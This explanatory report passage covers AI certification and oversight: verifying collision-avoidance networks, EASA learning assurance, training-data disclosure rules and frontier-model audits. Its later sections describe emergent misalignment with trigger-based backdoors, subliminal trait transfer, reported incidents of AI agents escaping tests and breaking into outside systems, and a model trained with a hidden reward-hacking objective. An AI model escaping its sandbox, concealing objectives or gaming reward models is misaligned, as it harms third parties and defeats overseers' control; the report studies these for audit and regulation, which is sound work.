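Earlier work towards certification had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if the system had not failed in any of them, the formula above would show only that it fails in fewer than two in a million encounters of the same kind. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove statements about every possible input within a range, so they wrote a program called Reluplex.

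A tiny network shows how such a proof can work. It has one input, x, and two nodes:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. She can't test infinitely many values, but she can reason about ranges. Each node is between 0 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 2. That bound is too loose, so she splits the inputs into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second node is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node is 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

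Within each case the network is a linear formula, and a standard method can quickly check whether any input breaks the property, but the number of cases makes checking them all difficult. Reluplex avoids most of them by starting with values that are allowed to break the max rule, repairing them one at a time, and splitting on a node only after repeated repairs. Often, splitting on about 10% of the nodes settled all the others.

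Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
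| Never "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

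Reluplex answered 166 of 171 questions, counting each network separately. This took about ten days of computing time, not including the runs that timed out. Earlier tools could handle only networks about a tenth of the size.

Reluplex can find that a network breaks a property, but people have to decide whether the property is worth requiring for certification. For the last property in the table, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the original lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. But when 35 networks failed the second property, the researchers judged their behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may recommend continuing a turn even when the intruder is far away.

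None of the ten properties covers whether an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, which Katz and colleagues left for later work. They also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so their results are not strictly proofs.

### Why proofs get slow, and what has changed since 2017

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so the time every known method takes can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the network. In the simplest approach, each extra node can double the number of cases to check. The time also depends on how wide a range of inputs the property covers. In one test, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that small changes to an input would not alter the advice for the smallest range of changes, and four hours for a range ten times as wide.

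Verification has become much faster since then. Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition, which eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine exercise. The tools get at most six hours to answer 186 questions about them, an average of less than two minutes each. In 2017 the average answer took almost an hour and a half, though on older hardware. The winning tool in 2026 uses roughly the same method as the engineer in the example. It calculates ranges for the nodes, layer by layer, on a graphics processor, and splits the problem where the ranges are too wide to settle the question.

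The networks are also larger. The biggest in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million weights, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the typical question about an image classifier is whether any slight change to one particular picture would change its label, which is much narrower than a question about every intruder directly ahead. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of neural networks "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

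An authority that relies on such proofs also has to trust the program that produces them. In two months, two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to build the program that came second in the 2026 competition. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, which is sensible if the result might be used to decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

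The bigger obstacle is probably writing down the property to be proved. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "directly ahead" with a few inequalities. A camera system that detects runways receives millions of pixels, and nobody can write inequalities that define which images contain a runway. An engineer might prove that slightly brightening one photograph doesn't change the network's output, but can't state "the network recognises every runway" in a form that a verifier could check.

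When an engineer can state the property a model must have, a proof can establish, before anyone uses the model, that the property holds across a whole range of inputs. Neither testing nor a review of the development process can do this. The inspector needs white-box access because the proof is about the model's weights.

### Learning assurance

For the many systems that no one can verify this way, EASA proposes learning assurance in place of traceability. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which covers the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements and work on inputs it hasn't seen. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops such systems, sets out the steps, from managing the data to verifying the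 model that will run on the aircraft.

A company building the runway camera would begin by defining the conditions in which the camera should work, called its operational design domain. These might be paved runways in daylight, seen from up to five kilometres away in visibility of at least that distance. The company then has to show that its training and test data match this domain and have accurate labels. This link between operating conditions and data replaces the link between requirements and code. An inspector could find gaps in the data without examining the model's weights by counting the images for each combination of weather, light and distance. She would find a gap, for example, if only 40 of 200,000 images showed a wet runway at dusk.

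The controls on training include a record that traces each version of the model from the raw data through the training runs to the final weights. Amsterdam's welfare model couldn't have met this standard, because city officials couldn't reproduce the split between training and test cases. If the company wants credit for the training process itself, it must also show that its training software is reliable.

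Next comes evidence of generalisation, meaning that the model works on new inputs from the same domain. EASA wants developers to put a number on this. One simple bound, which holds with 95% confidence for n independent test images, is

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 100,000 images, the last term is about 0.4 percentage points. If the model made no errors, the calculation from the start of this section gives a tighter limit of 3 errors in 100,000 images. Both are far above one in a billion. Both also assume that the test images are independent and come from the conditions pilots will meet, but successive frames of one video are nearly identical. Learning assurance therefore has the same limitation as flight testing, and it has no engineer's account of every line of code to compensate.

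Finally, the company freezes the model so that it no longer learns once it is in use, because all the evidence concerns one particular set of weights. An inspector can easily check that the weights haven't changed by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file on the aircraft with that of the approved version. The company must also show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer hasn't made it worse, and must reassess the evidence if it changes the hardware.

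EASA also wants engineers and certifiers to get technical explanations, and pilots to get information that helps them decide whether to rely on an output. EASA expects extra safety measures when nobody can fully explain a model. For instance, a conventional program could reject a runway position that contradicts the aircraft's navigation data.

### What the rules still exclude

Very little of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. It is partly meant to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, meant to apply the general specifications to particular areas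 of aviation, was planned for 2026, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), but had not appeared by September. Until the rules are final, EASA sets conditions for individual applications.

EASA's guidance is moving ahead of its rules. A June 2026 draft extends it to systems that operate with little or no human intervention, and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also warned that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

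The technical detail is supposed to come from a joint standard by two industry bodies, called ED-324 by EUROCAE in Europe and ARP6983 by SAE International in the United States. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of December 2026, the standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, gives 31 December as the new target.

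The draft that the working group presented in 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples before use and don't change afterwards. It leaves out cybersecurity and human factors. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. Most importantly, the standard goes no higher than level C, so it can't support approval of a model whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA's initial policy has the same limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group, which includes the authorities, hasn't agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

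The FAA has started with individual products. One of the first was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to pilots, who remain free to ignore it. Collins chose a level D function so that a mistake would do little harm while both sides worked out what evidence to ask for. It described the network, its operating domain, the training data and the test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, including one at Collins, present this as proof that existing procedures can handle machine learning. They have an interest in that conclusion, and a level D tool is weak evidence that the procedures would work for flight controls.

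The FAA is reportedly uneasy about the draft standard because it focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA wants each applicant to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA has decades of experience regulating how companies write software, but it wants more direct evidence of results when the software learns from data.

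The limit at level C depends on how much harm a failure could do, regardless of how thoroughly engineers can check a particular model. A collision-avoidance system that advises a wrong turn could cause a crash, so the first standard would probably exclude networks like those for ACAS Xu, even though engineers can prove more about them than about almost any camera system the standard would allow.

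## Training data: disclosure in the EU and California, sampling tests in China

An inspector can compare a runway camera's training images with the conditions in which it will work, but people may ask a chatbot about anything, so nobody can say exactly which data would match its use. The EU, California and China still have rules about the data used to train such models. Developers have to describe the data publicly in the EU and California, and are supposed to screen it and test samples in China.

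### What developers must publish

Since August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, even if the model is free and open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum fines that developers of hiring software face. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

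California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI, free or paid, that was released since 2022 and is available to Californians (State of California, *Civil Code section 3111*). The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that the law isn't limited to large developers, so a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may also have to comply.

| | EU summary | California documentation |
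|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges each for text, images, audio and video | Number of data points, as a general range |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names and the top 10% of domains | No separate item |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
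| Copyright | Steps taken to respect opt-outs | Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent |
| People's data | Whether it comes from the developer's users, and through which services | Whether it includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
| Synthetic data (made by AI) | Names of the models that made it | Whether the developer used it |
| Processing | Steps taken to remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
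| Dates | Latest collection date and crawling period | Collection period and date of first use |

California also requires developers to describe the types of data and how the datasets serve the system's purpose.

The European form is more specific, but its thresholds let developers leave some sources unnamed. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used in training. A developer that used 40 public text datasets of equal size could describe them in general terms without naming any, because each would be 2.5% of the total. The domain list covers the tenth of websites that supplied the most content. A developer that scraped a million domains would have to list 100,000, and a small recipe site would probably not be among them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it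 was also unclear whether developers should work out the top tenth separately for each type of content, such as text or images, or for everything together.

The size ranges are very wide. For text, the highest range covers everything above 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Maynard, who compiles a dataset of the summaries, found that the training data for Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell in the same range as that of an open model with only three billion weights.

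### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft that didn't mention the law. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker based on the paper's method, now lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one.

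The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss project behind the open model Apertus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, which isn't quite the same as how much a reader learns. Bria, a company that trains only on licensed images, got high grades partly because the form requires little information about licensed data.

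OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a fair example of what a large developer publishes. OpenAI ticked the highest range for text, images, audio and video. The only public dataset it named was Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and it didn't specify which dated versions it had used. Instead of the list of domains, it described kinds of website, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". This omission is common. The AI Accountability Lab reviewed 38 summaries for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. OpenAI did name three earlier models that had generated synthetic data. It also named its crawler, which site owners need to know to block it.

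OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. In it, OpenAI gives the amount of data as "trillions of tokens" and says that some of it may be under copyright or contain personal information, but names no dataset. Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

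OpenAI's two documents are also hard to reconcile. In its California document, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018, but in its EU document it gives March 2013 as the start of its crawling period. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earlier date may refer to pages that someone else had saved, though an outsider can't confirm this.

### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers often object that details of their data are trade secrets. The Commission partly accepted this. Its template doesn't require developers to report the proportions of different sources, and it lets them keep their curation methods private. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* argues that trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding everything, because people need to know about sources and processing to exercise their legal rights.

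Elon Musk's company xAI challenged California's AB 2013 in court, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels it to speak in violation of the First. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that a federal court denied the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing. What OpenAI has published under the same law suggests that developers can comply without giving up trade secrets, though that could change if California started to insist on more detail.

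Copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to stay vague about their sources, since naming one may give its owner evidence without which a claim may fail. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles, and the Hungarian court referred several questions to the CJEU. In a November opinion, which advises the judges but doesn't bind them, Advocate General Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the company's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

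The publisher might have learned from a complete list of domains whether its site was in the data. The Commission only recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask this, and the AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular work. The Office has started to enforce the rules, though. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some concerned copyright.

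### The decisions behind a dataset

Orr argues that disclosing a dataset's contents in more detail wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't reveal why the developer included them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own crawlers, but the public doesn't know how these find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Developers then filter the collected pages, often by trial and error. They tend to document this afterwards as an orderly process, so readers can't see where someone might have decided differently.

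Two developers could both start with Common Crawl, with one keeping pages that resemble textbooks and the other keeping long forum conversations. Their models could be very different, but both developers would name Common Crawl and might tick the same size range. The European template applies to the data left after filtering, and it explicitly exempts the selection of data to make a model more capable. Orr's criticism is therefore correct for the EU.

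California comes closer to what Orr wants, because it requires developers to state the purpose of any cleaning or processing. OpenAI said it processes its data "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models", which would be true of almost any filter. A duty to give reasons probably won't achieve much unless someone can compare the reasons with the developer's internal records.

### China's sampling test

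China's approach gives inspectors something to measure. National Technical Committee 260, which writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published the first version of the requirements, TC260-003, in 2024 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Companies use it when they register a generative AI service with the authorities. They can hire an outside assessor or assess themselves, in which case the responsible managers must sign the assessment.

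The successor, GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. GB/T marks a voluntary standard, but this one supports the registration process. Its main steps for training data are as follows.

1. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or a supplier, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source.
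2. After collecting the data, it samples each source again and discards any that exceeds the same limit.
3. It filters all the data, using keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) and spot checks by people.
4. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The 2024 version required 4,000 items from the whole dataset.
5. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

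The 29 categories of unacceptable content include ethnic discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy, but also incitement to subvert state power and harm to the national image. *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's translation of a draft companion standard on training data, explains in a note that "safety" in the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

The standard also contains an outcome rule, which requires at least 90% of the model's sampled answers to be acceptable. Under the 2024 version, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

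An inspector could check compliance with the Chinese requirements more easily than the accuracy of a European summary. She can repeat the sampling, and for scraped data she can pick 1,000 items and check whether the company recorded when and where it got them. A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the overall share of bad content. The company passes if the sample contains no more than 160 bad items. If 5% of its data were bad, the sample would contain about 200, and the company would pass by chance less than once in 500 attempts.

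The sample is much less useful for finding anything rare. If a pattern occurs once in 100,000 items, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9%

If one item in 100,000 contains a particular kind of harmful content, a dataset of 10 billion items holds 100,000 examples of it, but about 24 in 25 random samples of 4,000 items would contain none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one example, the company would need to check about 300,000 items, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. If a reader did find one harmful item among the 4,000, the company would still pass, with a score of 99.98%.

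The software check covers far more data and would include about 10,000 of the examples, but keywords and classifiers find only the kinds of content they were designed to find. The standard separately requires companies to inspect the model for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), which this kind of sampling could easily miss.

### How insecure code changed a model's other answers

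According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), the disclosure laws came about partly because academics had called for a kind of nutrition label for AI. Nutrition labels are useful because doctors know roughly how too much salt affects people. Inspecting training data would be similarly useful if people knew how a given kind of data affects a model.

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues found an unexpected effect of fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small, specialised dataset. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code, and when asked about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

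OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it wasn't limited to code. Incorrect advice in other fields, such as health, caused even more misalignment. Some of the wrong answers were absurd, such as telling people never to see a doctor, while others were technical and plausible. The plausible ones had a slightly larger effect and are harder for inspectors to spot.

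*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) has more recent figures for three models, one fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its field, eight times per question.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers out of 1,344 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3% |

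So the change was broad, but most answers were still not misaligned.

The effect also depends on details that an inspector counting security flaws in the training data would miss. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the misalignment didn't appear, although the code in the answers was the same. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger, and it was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so someone testing the finished model without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

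The model a developer starts with also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after fine-tuning varied a lot between questions, and that they could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. None of the several training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

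A company following the Chinese standard might catch a dataset like this, because it has to check a sample from every batch of labelled examples and redo the batch if it finds mistakes. But a reviewer who found insecure code in 2024 would have worried about the code itself, without expecting that training on it could make a model give hostile answers to questions on other subjects. A reviewer today would know about that risk. Inspectors can gradually learn what to look for from experiments like these, but only after someone has measured how a model behaved.

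### Passing on a preference through numbers

Subliminal learning is an odder case, because a model picks up a trait from data in which even a perfect reader would find nothing wrong. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat an experiment that Cloud and colleagues devised in 2025. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discard every reply that contains anything else. Finally, they fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these replies. When they ask the student to name its favourite animal, it often chooses cats.

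Cloud and colleagues found that this happened only when the teacher and the student started as the same model. This is probably because the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks. When a student with the same weights learns to imitate those numbers, its weights may shift in a way that also changes which animal it prefers.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is quite fragile. In their tests on open models, it appeared only with LoRA, a cheap and common way to fine-tune. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables of numbers, B and A:

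W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

Here α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. Before training, the student named wolves in 9% of its answers. After training with a teacher that favored wolves, it named them in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

The student also had to be given the same background instructions when questioned as in training. The table shows how often it named wolves at rank 32 when the instructions identified it as Qwen (its real name), identified it as ChatGPT, or were blank.

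| Instructions in training | Asked as Qwen | Asked with none | Asked as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

These results make it less likely that models routinely pick up hidden traits from each other's data. They aren't conclusive, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Emergent misalignment is better evidence against relying on data inspections, since several groups have produced it with different data.

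But the fragility also makes an inspector's job harder. The same kind of data from the same teacher gave a student with a strong preference for wolves or none, depending on one setting. To predict the result, she would need a record of the training run as well as the data. Testing the finished model could also miss the preference, since she would hardly notice it if she tested the Qwen-trained student with blank instructions.

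### What data records are still good for

Tracing a known fault back to the data is easier than predicting a fault from the data. Suppose a company's coding assistant starts recommending an unsafe way to store passwords. If the company kept its datasets and settings, its engineers can search for similar advice, remove it, retrain the model and see whether the fault goes away. The experiments above established causes in much the same way, by changing only the data. A public summary of the training data is far too general for this kind of search.

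Records can also settle disputes about the data itself. A log of page addresses and collection dates could show whether Google trained Gemini on a publisher's articles, regardless of how the chatbot behaves. Similarly, a monitor can check the dates of RealPage's training data against the age limits without knowing what effect old data has on rents.

Even a summary can sometimes make a particular cause unlikely. For example, GPT-6 Astra probably didn't inherit hidden traits from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, although OpenAI trained it partly on their text. Such subliminal learning seems to require a shared starting point, and OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra isn't a modified version of an earlier model. A dataset's absence from a European summary is much weaker evidence that the developer didn't use it, because it may have made up less than 3% of the public data.

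## Frontier AI developers: access to models and training records

A public summary of training data doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic built a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models). Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand much more, including access to the models. It began using this power weeks after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

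### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

If the answers aren't enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a risk on a European scale, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Its evaluators may get every level of access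 that the developer's employees have, and it can order the developer to switch off logs that would record what they do. This is white-box access, and together with the documents it comes close to full outside-the-box access. Training data isn't on the regulation's list, so the Commission would probably request it under Article 91.

The Commission can also require a developer to correct problems or reduce risks, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

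Until August, access was voluntary. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, IAPP reported, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access, according to Agence Europe.

The EU sent its first formal information requests in late August to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most advanced ones, got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk, Mätzler reports. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that requests had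 covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, the AI Office requested information about two incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI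 Office considered them insufficient. The Commission hasn't announced a finding that either company broke the law.

### Whether the law covers an escape from a test

The AI Act may not apply to these incidents at all, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once an escaped model affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

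Both sides can find support in the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and an escape is an accident. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. But Article 55 may not cover an unreleased model. Both companies sell other models in the EU, so the Office could perhaps ask about their testing practices when it checks those models.

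If Scannell is right, the Act's design rules lose the advantage of applying before harm occurs, because an inspector can't enforce them until a company puts the model on sale, and these models caused harm before then.

### What different kinds of access allow an auditor to conclude

The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach so far has been much more limited than what the Commission could order. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Investigators with such limited access can reconstruct what happened, as far as the company's records are complete, but they can't test whether the model would do it again. The breach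 also didn't trigger a mandatory report in California, where the law on frontier developers defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI assurance levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company gives her and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, she sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the company as a whole. She assumes even less at levels 3 and 4, and at level 4 she can rule out that the company has deceived her about anything important.

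Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help anyone attack a computer network. At level 1, an auditor might try thousands of requests on the version she was given and read the company's own test results. At level 2, she might also interview staff, read incident reports and find out whether employees use a version without the safeguards. To reach level 4, she would need to establish that nobody had swapped the model she tested or withheld any records.

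Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced. They say levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. No auditor can yet guarantee that a frontier developer hasn't deceived them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit if audits became common, but they are frank about this limit.

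Auditors sometimes lack resources other than access. Goyal and colleagues compared access with the number of queries an auditor may send to the model and the size of the program, or "probe", that she uses to analyse the answers. For every combination of the three, they trained a probe on cases where they knew the truth and tested it on new cases.

Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Take a lender's model that approves 62% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 12 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know this submits n applications chosen at random, half from men and half from women, and compares the approval rates. Her estimate will typically be off by about

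√[ (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (n/2) ]

With 100 applications, her uncertainty is 10 points, so she can barely distinguish the real gap from no gap. It falls to 1 point with 10,000 applications. Seeing the model's internal calculations for the same 100 applications would help much less than the larger sample, because most of her uncertainty comes from which 100 people she happened to pick.

Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,650 small classifiers they had trained on artificial data to have gaps of different sizes. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries per classifier. More queries and a larger probe improved its estimates more than access to the internals did. If, for example, a large probe with 40 queries did as well as a small one with 80, the two would be interchangeable. A regulator who knew such trade-offs could accept more queries in place of access to the weights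 when a developer refused to show them.

The results were different in the second task, where the developer sometimes cheated by running an input other than the one the auditor had sent and reporting that answer instead. A lender could do this by running a man's application whenever an auditor submitted a woman's. Both applications might be approved, but they would produce different numbers inside the model. Access to those numbers was decisive in this task. The early layers of the network helped most, presumably because they are closest to the input and still carry traces of what the model actually processed.

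The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to one layer of a model's internal activity made a crucial difference, and access to further layers added little. When the lies were of a kind the probe hadn't been trained on, more access didn't always help, but a larger probe still helped.

These experiments are a first attempt. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and a better probe might do more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues also left out documents, logs and staff interviews, on which Brundage's higher levels depend. Lawmakers can still use the general result, which is that an auditor mostly needs queries to measure an honest developer's model but needs to see inside the model if the developer might be dishonest.

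### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Anthropic ran a more realistic test of how much access helps investigators, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers trained a language model to have an objective it wouldn't disclose, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers often use to train chatbots and which score answers roughly as human raters would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They first trained the chatbot on made-up documents describing all these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of doing whatever its training indicated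 reward models would score highly. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams used several methods, including tricking the model into revealing more than it should, searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity.

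For the last of these they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activity down into parts that people can label. When a language model reads a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. The autoencoder approximates h as a sum of fixed patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by a strength a₁, a₂ and so on. Training looks for patterns and strengths that minimise

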